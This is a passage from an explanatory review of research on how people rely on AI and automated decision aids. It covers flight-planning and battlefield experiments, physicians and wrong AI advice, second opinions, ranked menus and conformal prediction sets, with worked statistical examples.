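Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with only one pilot in the group that could request routes and none in the automatic group. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind display and so, according to Layton and colleagues, didn't realize they would face headwinds.

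Pilots with more help didn't necessarily understand the winds better. Only three of the ten pilots who could request routes looked at the winds, compared with seven in the sketching group. The computer still led nine of the ten north, the better route, though most of them hadn't seen the winds that made it better. Accepting a route without checking this information is harmless in a case like this, but it is dangerous in a case like the third.

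In Case 4, the northern route saved about 2% in fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting toward it. A third of all the pilots went south to be safer. Layton and colleagues found no clear effect of the program's design in this case, which had no settled right answer to judge the pilots against.

### What groups of ten can prove

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same 30 pilots, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four of ten pilots in one group and one of ten in the other. Even if the automatic suggestion had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

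The true rates could also be very different from the observed ones. Four out of ten is compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 12% to 74%, and one out of ten with a rate of under 1% to about 45%. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, researchers would need more than 30 pilots per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The evidence from Case 1 is much firmer. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 18 of 20 pilots versus 2 of 10. The Case 2 result was also statistically significant, though only just. So the experiment shows convincingly that a computer's suggested route influences which route pilots choose. There is weaker evidence that this influence leads to bad choices, because only Case 3 had a poor suggestion. Case 3 also came after two cases in which the computer's route was good, which may have made the pilots more trusting.

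The think-aloud records don't depend on these percentages. They can't establish how common early closure is, but they show that experienced professionals can explore an alternative, prefer it on reflection, and still accept the computer's worse answer.

The same research group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) discuss the pilots and dispatchers together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, and conclude that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can change how that person understands the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push people toward a poor decision.

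If the dispatchers were split evenly, each group had only nine, so the repeat taken alone has the same statistical limits as the original. It still suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to pilots. But it used the same program and storms, so it can't show how much the result depends on them.

Layton and colleagues thought one remedy might be for the computer to display the best route on each side of a storm and have the pilot choose. They reasoned that choosing would require pilots to look at the data and might lead them to ask which route would be better if the forecast was wrong. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. They didn't test this remedy in the experiment.

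### One option, three options or all of them

An experiment that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published in 2007 comes closer to a direct test. Its 18 participants worked on a simulated battlefield, where they had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe four kinds of help that the participants received:

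- a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with information such as the distances between them, but no advice about which to choose
- a list of all possible pairings in order of priority
- the top three pairings
- the single best pairing

Of the four forms of support, the first is information support and the other three are decision support. The three forms of decision support differed in how many options they displayed. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

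When the advice was right, all four kinds of help made decisions more accurate. Decision support helped more than information support, and shorter lists helped more than longer ones, so showing only the best pairing helped most. Correct decision support also made people considerably faster.

When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of decision support, but not with information support. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. Parasuraman and colleagues explain that people who rarely see an aid fail have less reason to check it, so each failure reduces accuracy more.

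Manzey and colleagues wrote that the same experiment showed the greatest harm from an aid that named one best decision. Parasuraman, who helped run the experiment, described a drastic drop with all three forms of the aid. Even if the single recommendation was somewhat worse, a longer list offered little protection.

When the aid was wrong, participants who saw the full ranked list became less accurate, even though the list contained every possible pairing, including the right one. This suggests that showing more options is not enough to prevent early closure. If participants mainly looked at the top item, the ranking may have worked like a single recommendation.

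Participants with information support also saw several options, but not which one the computer ranked highest. They could also see the underlying data, which Parasuraman and colleagues say decision support tends to hide. The harm could therefore come from the ranking, the missing data or both. The number of options could also matter, since an experiment with 18 participants could have missed moderate differences between the three lists.

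A 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury also supports this. In a simulated air-defense task, the aid's errors did more harm when it recommended how to identify a target than when it only gave information about the target's status.

Parasuraman and colleagues use these results to recommend a moderate level of decision support for dangerous work, with room for the operator's own judgment. I don't think the battlefield results support achieving this by changing the length of a ranked list. The moderate level in that experiment showed the top three pairings, which offered little protection. The results better support displaying the options with their data but without ranking them, although decisions would be slower and less accurate whenever the aid is right.

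### When outcomes contradict the AI

The pilots and the battlefield participants had to spot a mistake by thinking about the case. Mistakes should be easier to spot when results come in that contradict the advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who reported being physicians.

Participants decided whether to treat each of a series of fictitious patients, whom an AI had labeled as either highly sensitive or barely sensitive to the treatment. The labels were wrong, because the treatment worked equally well for everyone, and participants received feedback from which they could have learned this. The treatment was moderately effective in the first of two experiments and had no effect in the second.

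Physicians in both experiments generally trusted the labels and failed to use the feedback to correct them. Vinas and colleagues found that the physicians in the second experiment also didn't realize the treatment was useless.

One possible reason is that the physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. Suppose half of all patients recover with or without a useless treatment. If the "highly sensitive" label leads a physician to treat 18 of the 20 patients in that group, she will see about nine recoveries after treatment. She has only two untreated patients to compare them with, so she may never discover that patients recover just as often without treatment. Similarly, a pilot who flies the suggested route never finds out how the other one would have gone.

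The labels were classifications rather than recommended actions. Because the drug was imaginary, the physicians also had no medical knowledge to challenge them with. In a real clinic, they might know the drug, or know that a label like this one is often wrong. They would also have to learn from fewer outcomes that took longer to appear, often without knowing what would have happened under another treatment.

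Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), when physicians could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In another group, the physicians never saw the AI's suggestions, but their diagnosis still matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%).

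The difference of about 16 percentage points could reflect a substantial effect or just chance (p = 0.09).

### People who discount the advice

People can also give advice too little weight. A 2026 experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners provides evidence that doctors sometimes discount AI advice. In the pooled advice experiments described earlier, people moved, on average, only part of the way toward the advice.

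A general practitioner is sometimes right to discount an AI's recommendation when the AI lacks information the doctor has. The doctor may know that a patient tends to play down symptoms, or may notice something in the consultation that never reaches the record. A researcher who compares the doctor's decision only with the AI's recommendation would wrongly count this justified discounting as underreliance.

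Timing might explain part of the conflict between these findings and those from the flight-planning experiment. In experiments that measure how far people move toward advice, participants already have their own answer when the advice arrives. The pilots in the automatic group had no plan when they saw the computer's route, and someone without a plan may build the whole search around the suggestion. Fear of blame may matter too, since following the computer can be easier to defend than rejecting its suggestion.

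Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who have already formed their own answer. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing what they took to be an AI's advice. On everyday cases with correct advice, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

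## Ranked options and second opinions

Some pilots in the flight-planning experiment accepted a poor route because they had no better one in mind. An option menu could have put a better route on the screen, but the pilots would still have had to choose it. An identity separates these two steps:

accuracy = coverage × chance of picking the right item + (1 − coverage) × chance of finding the right answer outside the menu

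The same calculation works for a single recommendation, which is a menu with one item. Suppose an aid's recommendation is right 75% of the time, and people follow it in 95% of those cases and find the right answer themselves in 30% of the rest. Their accuracy is then 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 78.75%.

Now suppose the aid instead shows its five most likely answers, which raises the chance of including the right one to 90%. When the right answer is shown, people pick it 80% of the time. When it isn't, they think of it only 10% of the time, because five plausible options make looking further seem less necessary. Their accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 73%.

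The menu includes the right answer in 15 more cases out of 100 than the single recommendation does, yet people who see the menu get about six fewer right. They would do better by always choosing the top item, which is right 75% of the time. To match the people who see a single recommendation, they would have to pick correctly in about 86% of the cases where the menu includes the right answer.

How hard that is depends on how the extra options affect people's trust in the top item. The right answer is at the top of the menu in 75 cases and lower down in 15. If people still choose the top item in 95% of the 75, they need to find the right answer in only six or seven of the 15. If the alternatives reduce that share to 90%, they need to find it in about ten of the 15.

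### When a shortlist beats both the person and the program

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) worked out mathematically when a person choosing from a program's menu should do better than either would alone. In their model, the program ranks all the options and shows the top few, and the person picks whichever of those she ranks highest. She can't choose anything else, so the second half of the identity is zero. Both rankings contain random errors, and rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely.

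Suppose treatment A is best, B is second and C is worst. The program ranks them C, A, B, and the physician ranks them B, A, C, so each alone would choose wrongly. But if the program limits the physician to its top two, C and A, she picks A. Offering two options can also lead to a worse choice. If the program ranks them A, C, B and the physician ranks them B, C, A, she sees A and C and picks C, although the program alone would have chosen correctly.

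Donahue and colleagues prove that the physician corrects the program's wrong answer in exactly as many combinations of rankings as she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A menu therefore helps only if the combinations that lead to corrections are more likely to occur. With a menu of two, they always are when the physician and the program are equally accurate and make errors independently.

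The gain can be small. In the model, if the person and the program would each find the best of three options 67% of the time alone, together they find it 69% of the time. The two-option menu contains the best option 91% of the time, so most of the remaining errors happen when the person picks from it.

The result changes if the person anchors on the program's order. In the extreme case, she treats that order as the truth and contributes only her own errors, so accuracy in the same example falls to 55%. Donahue and colleagues prove that with anchoring this strong, showing two or more items is always worse than letting the program choose. In their simulations, menus still helped when the anchoring was weak, especially short ones.

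They also find that a program can help a person who is somewhat more accurate than it is, but that a person rarely helps a more accurate program. Once the program's options almost always include the best one, improving the program further adds little, while a more accurate person still chooses better among them. This fits the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone only when the people alone were better than the AI.

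### A second opinion on every case

A second opinion creates a menu of two options whenever the advisers disagree. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on second opinions. Participants judged whether each of 20 movie reviews was positive or negative. They all saw the same AI's answers, which were right for 15 reviews and wrong for five.

In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw the judgment of another online worker. These judgments came from workers who had read the same reviews without AI. Depending on the group, the workers agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

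All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, without significantly changing accuracy. Among the workers who agreed with the AI most often, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rise in underreliance applied to three times as many reviews as the fall in overreliance. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time, and reduce it if the AI were right more often.

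When a question has only two possible answers and the other worker disagrees with the AI, one of them must be right. Participants then had to choose the correct answer, and they weren't good at it. Disagreement made participants less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and agreement did not make them more likely to follow it.

The quality of the second opinions may explain part of this. The agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed with the AI most often were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed least often about 42%, which is worse than guessing. A physician would get better second opinions from a competent colleague.

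In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a worker and others that it came from another AI. The opinions were the same, and the label made no significant difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, overreliance fell in three of them, and accuracy was significantly lower in two.

The third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions on request. Underreliance still rose, and this time the fall in overreliance was not statistically significant. Only about a third of the participants who could request a second opinion did so.

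Lu and colleagues then compared people who had asked for a second opinion at least once with similar people who had no such option. Among 31 people whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches, and underreliance did not rise significantly. Among 44 people whose second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, overreliance fell but underreliance rose.

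The result for the 31 is promising but weak. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits doesn't capture. The main tests in all three experiments also treated each decision as a separate observation, although each participant made 20, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

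### Panels of AI advisers

With more than two advisers, people can also count how many support each answer. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people, 260 of whom took part in a comparison of one, three and five AI advisers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see the partner again. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64% of the time on average.

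In the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The difference in the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. But accuracy in the dating task was somewhat higher with five than with one (p = 0.064), and the groups were small, so the experiment doesn't establish that five advisers are worse than three.

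Agreement among the advisers had a much clearer effect than their number. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when their own first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: unanimous / split panel | Kept a right first answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / split panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
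| Dating | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

People were right to take unanimity seriously. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, a unanimous panel is right about 93% of the time. Three copies of the same model, however, always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. The advisers in this experiment were partly independent, because Tsuchiya and Baba built them from different samples of the same data. Users who see three matching answers usually can't tell how independent they are, and Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could create an artificial majority by running many AI advisers.

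With five advisers, a single dissenter considerably reduced switching in two of the tasks. In the reoffending task, people switched to the panel's answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous and to the majority's answer 38% of the time when one adviser disagreed. Accuracy still improved after advice when the panel split four to one. When it split three to two, advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. This may be why the larger panels added little.

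Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 people three advisers with names, faces and a conversational style. This did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

### A second candidate that is also wrong

A second option can help only if it is sometimes right when the first one is wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested a display that showed two options and explained the difference between them. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences.

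One group saw the AI's suggestion with the reasons for it. Another group also saw what "many people" would choose, and the explanation covered only how the two exercises differed. For a retired woman who wants more muscle and flexibility, for example, this group saw resistance training as the popular choice and Pilates as the AI's suggestion, with the explanation that resistance training might build more muscle but Pilates would do more for her flexibility.

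The second candidate did not reduce overreliance. Both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working without AI on the same cases.

Buçinca and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When they wanted the AI to err, they had it suggest the most popular wrong answer first and the next most popular second. Participants were therefore comparing two poor options, and they tended to choose the better one. In terms of the identity, adding the second item left coverage at about 71%, the same as for a single recommendation.

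In another group, the second exercise was random, so it would have been correct in about a sixth of the cases where the AI was wrong. Overreliance in this group was 54%, not significantly lower. The explanations also always supported the AI's choice, which may have weakened any benefit of seeing an alternative. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to two candidates presented evenly, with the right answer sometimes in second place.

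Seeing the popular choice beside the AI's suggestion did help people learn. On later cases without AI, participants who had seen both were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen only the AI's suggestion with its reasons and 32% for those who had never had AI help. A second candidate can therefore improve people's later independent judgment even if it doesn't protect them from the AI's errors while they are using it. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, so it isn't clear how long the benefit lasts.

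### Order, decoys and extra options

A ranked menu also shows people which answer the aid rates most likely. The ranked lists in the battlefield experiment may have offered so little protection because people anchored on that order. A designer could shuffle the items, but the order is often useful. In the invented example at the start of this section, the top item is right in 75 of the 90 cases where the menu contains the right answer, and shuffling would hide which item that is.

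Layout can influence choices even without a ranking. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues on how menus group treatments. Physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when those treatments were grouped on one line and each preferred treatment had its own line.

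An option that almost nobody chooses, which psychologists call a decoy, can also change which of the others people prefer. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) asked clinicians which Covid-19 patient should get the only available ventilator. With it, patient A had a 25% chance of survival and patient B had a 21% chance. If they survived, A could expect to live 11 years and B 15 years. Of the clinicians who saw only these two patients, 37% chose B.

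Other clinicians also saw a third patient, with a 16% chance of survival and a life expectancy of 13 years, both lower than B's. Only 1% of these clinicians chose the third patient, but the share choosing B rose to 45%.

Among laypeople, the share choosing B rose from 38% to 48% in the ventilator scenario but hardly changed in a similar scenario about a scarce drug, so the effect isn't dependable. The participants were also making a value judgment with no right answer. A decoy may matter less to a physician diagnosing a patient, since she can order a test. The risk is more obvious in menus of treatments or plans, where the options involve trade-offs. If an aid lists a plan alongside an inferior version of it, the plan may look better than it would without that version.

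More options may also lead people to put off choosing and stay with the existing plan. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir reported this effect among physicians deciding about a patient with osteoarthritis. The existing plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the physicians could choose to try a drug as well. According to Altinger and colleagues' summary, 47% chose to try a drug when there was one available, but only 28% did when there were two.

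Altinger and colleagues repeated this scenario with 402 American primary care physicians and added a second one, about a patient with back pain who asks for more opioids. Contrary to the earlier result, physicians across both scenarios chose an alternative more often when they saw two or more (62% of decisions) than when they saw one (44%). The effect was larger in the opioid scenario, where the share rose from 31% to 56%.

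Careless answers could explain part of this increase, because someone who picks at random from a longer list of alternatives is less likely to choose the existing plan. But Altinger and colleagues excluded people who answered too quickly or failed attention checks. Random picking would also have raised the share further with three or four alternatives, but the share stayed between 55% and 59%. The alternatives were all similar anti-inflammatory drugs, so physicians may have treated them as one category and decided only whether to use one.

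Altinger and colleagues also cite another recent study that failed to reproduce the 1995 result. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a second alternative will make physicians stick with what they were already doing. Neither experiment shows whether more options lead to better decisions, since Altinger and colleagues wrote their scenarios so that every choice was reasonable.

The evidence on much longer lists comes mainly from shopping, where researchers have long warned of choice overload, the idea that too many options put people off or lead them to choose badly. *Decisions with ChatGPT* reports five studies that complicate this idea. In the first two, people responded well to ChatGPT recommendations with 60 options. Later studies found that reactions to long lists depended on whether a human or an AI had made the recommendations, and that people particularly preferred ChatGPT when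 there were many options. These results concern what people preferred, not how often they found the right answer, and people can like a long list but still choose badly from it.

### How long a menu should be

Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, treat the length of a menu as an optimization problem. In their model, a shopper describes what she wants, an AI assistant shows her n products, and she chooses the one she likes best. Her payoff is

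value of the best product shown − a × log(n) − b × information in her description

where a sets the cost of searching the menu and b the cost of describing her preferences. The logarithm means that going from 20 products to 40 costs her no more than going from one to two.

The best menu length depends on how much the user leaves unsaid. If describing her preferences takes more effort, she should say less and the assistant should show more products to cover the possibilities. Dong and colleagues find that when the assistant samples products according to how likely each is to be her favorite, a partial description combined with a menu can be best. When the assistant instead tilts its choices toward her description by the ideal amount, she should rely entirely on describing or entirely on searching, whichever takes less effort. These results apply to products with many features. For one example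 with 15 features, Dong and colleagues give a best length of 15 products, although their rounded figures would give nine or ten.

Dong and colleagues' model is less useful for decisions with a right answer, because a physician gains little from a diagnosis that is only close, while a shopper can be happy with a product close to her favorite. They also assume that the shopper always identifies the best item on the menu, so in their model a longer menu takes more effort but never causes a mistake.

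The table extends the invented example from the start of this section to show how much this assumption matters. The last two columns give accuracy at the picking rates shown and with perfect picking.

| Items shown | Coverage | Picks the right item if shown | Finds the right answer if not shown | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% | 30% | 78.8% | 82.5% |
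| 2 | 85% | 92% | 20% | 81.2% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 87% | 15% | 78.4% | 89.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 73.0% | 91.0% |

If people always pick the correct answer when it is on the menu, accuracy rises with every increase in menu length. At the lower picking rates, the two-item menu is the most accurate, and the five-item menu is less accurate than a single recommendation. Different picking rates would give a different best length. A designer can calculate coverage from past cases with known answers, but has to test the menu on people to learn how well they pick from it.

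## Prediction sets whose length shows the system's uncertainty

A crude way to build a prediction set is to add answers until their combined probability passes a chosen rate, such as 90%. This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and image and text classifiers are often overconfident. An overconfident model's 90% sets might contain the right answer only 75% of the time.

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, finds the cutoff by checking the model against past cases with known answers, rather than assuming the model's probabilities are accurate.

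### Building a set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which has four steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the true answer surprised the model.
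3. Choose an error rate α, the share of sets that may miss the right answer. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and include each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has nine calibration cases, with scores of .05, .10, .15, .20, .30, .35, .45, .60 and .90, and accepts an error rate of 0.2. The cutoff is the eighth lowest score, .60, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. A label's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives it, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%.

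If the model rates a patient as 85% likely to have shingles, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it rates a patient as 48% likely to have a heart attack and 42% likely to have a torn aorta, the set contains both. No set can contain three diagnoses here, because three probabilities of at least 40% would add up to more than 100%.

For the man with chest pain in the earlier example, only "heart attack", at 45%, passes the 40% cutoff, so his set leaves out the torn aorta. With this simple score, a set can contain just one label even when the model gives that label a probability below 50%. If no label reaches 40%, the patient gets an empty set, even though the model is least certain about such patients.

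Researchers often avoid this by using a different score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. Sets then tend to grow as the model's uncertainty increases. The two largest experiments below used a version called RAPS, which adds a penalty to keep sets short.

### What the stated rate promises

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a new patient comes from the same population as the nine calibration cases, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. It lands in one of the lowest eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases her diagnosis is in the set. This holds even for a bad model, which produces high scores and therefore a high threshold, so its sets are long but still contain the right answer at the same rate.

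The 80% is an average over many patients and many possible draws of nine calibration cases, but a hospital has only one draw. With nine cases, the sets have about a one in five chance of containing the right answer less than 70% of the time, and a slightly larger chance of containing it more than 90% of the time. With 1,000 cases, coverage would rarely be more than three percentage points from 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few calibration cases because the formal guarantee holds for any number of them.

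Lower error rates require more data. For an error rate of 5%, the hospital would need the tenth lowest score, but it has only nine, so every set would have to include every label. To avoid this, it would need at least 19 cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) reached a related limit when it tried to certify caps on severe errors in three medical imaging settings. At a cap of 1%, there were too few severe cases to certify anything, even if the system had made no errors.

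Coverage can differ between groups as well. If sets contain the right diagnosis for 83% of 900 common cases and 53% of 100 rare ones, the overall rate is still 80%. A designer can calibrate separately for groups named in advance, given enough cases from each. But mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers call conformal sets "personalized" anyway. The guarantee can also fail when new cases differ from the calibration cases, for instance after a hospital buys a new scanner.

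### Prediction sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from a menu whose length varies. Their main experiment had 450 online participants and three tasks:

- naming an everyday object in a photograph taken from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds
- choosing which of ten emotions or attitudes a Reddit comment expressed
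- choosing which of 20 categories a name in a Wikipedia sentence belonged to, such as athlete or political party

For each task, 50 people worked without an aid, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set from the same model. Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the top-3 list contained the right answer and calibrated the conformal sets to contain it at the same rate. Neither display showed the model's ranking or probabilities. Participants could choose an answer outside the menu, and they learned the right answer after each case.

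The table gives the differences in accuracy in standard deviations (Cohen's d). All of them are statistically significant except the 0.3.

| Task | Average set length | List vs. no aid | Set vs. no aid | Set vs. list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In the emotion task, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time and people with lists 55.4%. The sets contained the right answer slightly less often than the lists (91.8% against 94.4%), so the gain came from better choices among the options. Even if every correct answer came from the set, people picked the right answer only about 64% of the time when the set contained it.

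Much of the benefit seems to come from one-item sets. In an unplanned analysis, Cresswell and colleagues found that sets improved accuracy most when they had only one item. A follow-up supports this. When they gave 50 new people longer sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.8 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before at each set length, but fewer of the sets had only one item.

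Cresswell and colleagues also looked at the adoption rate, the share of answers that people took from the menu.

| Task | Coverage stated to participants | Adoption with lists | Adoption with sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

They suggest that sets of varying length may show people more clearly when to trust the menu. The evidence for this is weak because the differences are at most two points, and an adoption rate, like any acceptance rate, doesn't show whether people trusted the right sets.

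On two of the three tasks, the model did better alone than people did with its help. Its top answer was right for 91.1% of the names and 67.2% of the comments, and the latter was eight percentage points better than people with prediction sets. People with an aid beat the model only in the object task, where its top answer was right 83.3% of the time.

The experiment had no group that saw a single recommendation, which is the comparison a designer would most want. A one-item set looks the same as a single recommendation but appears only when the model is fairly confident. The prediction sets' advantage over top-3 lists may therefore come mostly from not adding two wrong options to easy cases, which a single recommendation would also avoid.

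### Prediction sets against a single answer

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, had already made this comparison in an image labeling task. People who saw sets reported more trust in the aid and found it more useful than people who saw one prediction. But each group had only 15 people, too few to detect a realistic difference in accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues also point out that the researchers hand-picked images to highlight cases where the single prediction was wrong, which favors sets and invalidates the coverage guarantee.

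Babbar and colleagues noticed that conformal sets can become too long to help. They proposed leaving some cases entirely to the person, which allows shorter sets for the rest.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test. It divided 600 online participants among four displays: no aid, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. Each person labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels, and could search for labels the display didn't show. Four images were ordinary photographs like those in the model's training data. The other twelve had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike that data.

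The sets didn't help on easy images. People identified easy unfamiliar images correctly 89.6% of the time when shown the top answer, 85.7% when shown the top ten and 79.5% when shown a set, although all three displays always contained the right label. For half of these images, the sets averaged 28 labels.

On hard familiar images, people were most accurate when shown prediction sets averaging about eight labels (74.2%, against 64.5% with ten answers and 55.6% with one), though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Accuracy with prediction sets fell to 52.8% when they averaged about 50 labels.

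The table shows the results for hard, unfamiliar images, which Zhang and colleagues grouped by the length of the prediction set. Each cell gives people's accuracy, followed by how often the display contained the right label.

| Display | Shorter sets (average 30 labels) | Longer sets (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 23.6% / none shown | 52.2% / none shown |
| Top answer | 16.9% / 0% | 40.9% / 10% |
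| Top ten | 36.3% / 60% | 30.1% / 20% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% / 90% | 51.1% / 90% |

In both columns, people shown prediction sets did better than people shown either of the other displays. But in the second column they did no better than people without an aid, even though the right label was nearly always in the set. Finding it among 91 labels seems to have been about as hard as thinking of it without help.

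The top-ten result in that column suggests that menus in general can lower accuracy when they omit the right answer. The list contained the right label for only two of the ten images, and people who saw it were right 22 points less often than people who saw nothing, a larger drop than a single wrong answer caused. They could have searched for the label themselves, as the unaided group had to, but ten plausible wrong answers apparently misled many of them.

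Participants' descriptions of their strategies fit this. About 60% of those shown a single answer said they had used the tool's tree of labels to look for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% of those shown longer displays. So a single recommendation doesn't always make people stop searching early, although it seemed to for some of the airline pilots. People can decide to look further because the answer they see is obviously wrong, and a long menu can make them think they don't need to.

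This experiment is poor evidence that prediction sets help because their length varies. Zhang and colleagues didn't match coverage, so the sets had a large advantage on the hard unfamiliar images simply because they were longer than ten labels. The single answer and the top-ten list also came with probabilities and the sets didn't, which may partly explain why the sets did worse on easy images. Each column of the table is based on only ten images, and the particular images probably mattered a lot, because unaided people did far better on the images with longer sets, which were supposed to be harder.

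Across all 16 images, people were right 41% of the time without an aid, 63% with a single answer, 64% with the top ten answers and 66% with prediction sets. The mix of easy and hard images was artificial, and a different mix could easily change their ranking. Participants said they would pay about the same for each display: $1.70 for the single answer, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for the prediction sets.

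### What to do with a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A reliable probability is easy to act on. If a physician knows that the chance of a torn aorta is 15%, she can weigh the harm of missing it against the cost of a scan. With only a prediction set, she knows that a torn aorta is on the list, but not whether it is nearly as likely as a heart attack or barely made the cutoff.

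Suppose a doctor thinks a heart attack is 60% likely, a clot in the lung 30% and a torn aorta 10%. She then sees a prediction set, built for 80% coverage, that contains "heart attack" and "torn aorta". Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies she might follow.

She could use the set to check her own judgment, for example by giving the listed conditions a combined 80% probability, split in proportion to her earlier estimates, and leaving 20% for the rest. That would put a heart attack at 69%, a clot in the lung at 20% and a torn aorta at 11%. Or she could treat the set as a shortlist, drop the clot in the lung and consider the other two equally likely, which would put the torn aorta at 50%. A very cautious physician might ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment with the least bad worst case among the listed conditions, so she would withhold a clot-dissolving drug until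 a scan had ruled out a torn aorta.

These strategies give very different estimates of the risk from the same set, and she can't tell from the coverage rate which to use. The first also treats 80% as the chance that this particular set is right, though 80% is only an average across sets. The screen in Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task encouraged the same reading by showing a 92% probability that the answer was one of those listed.

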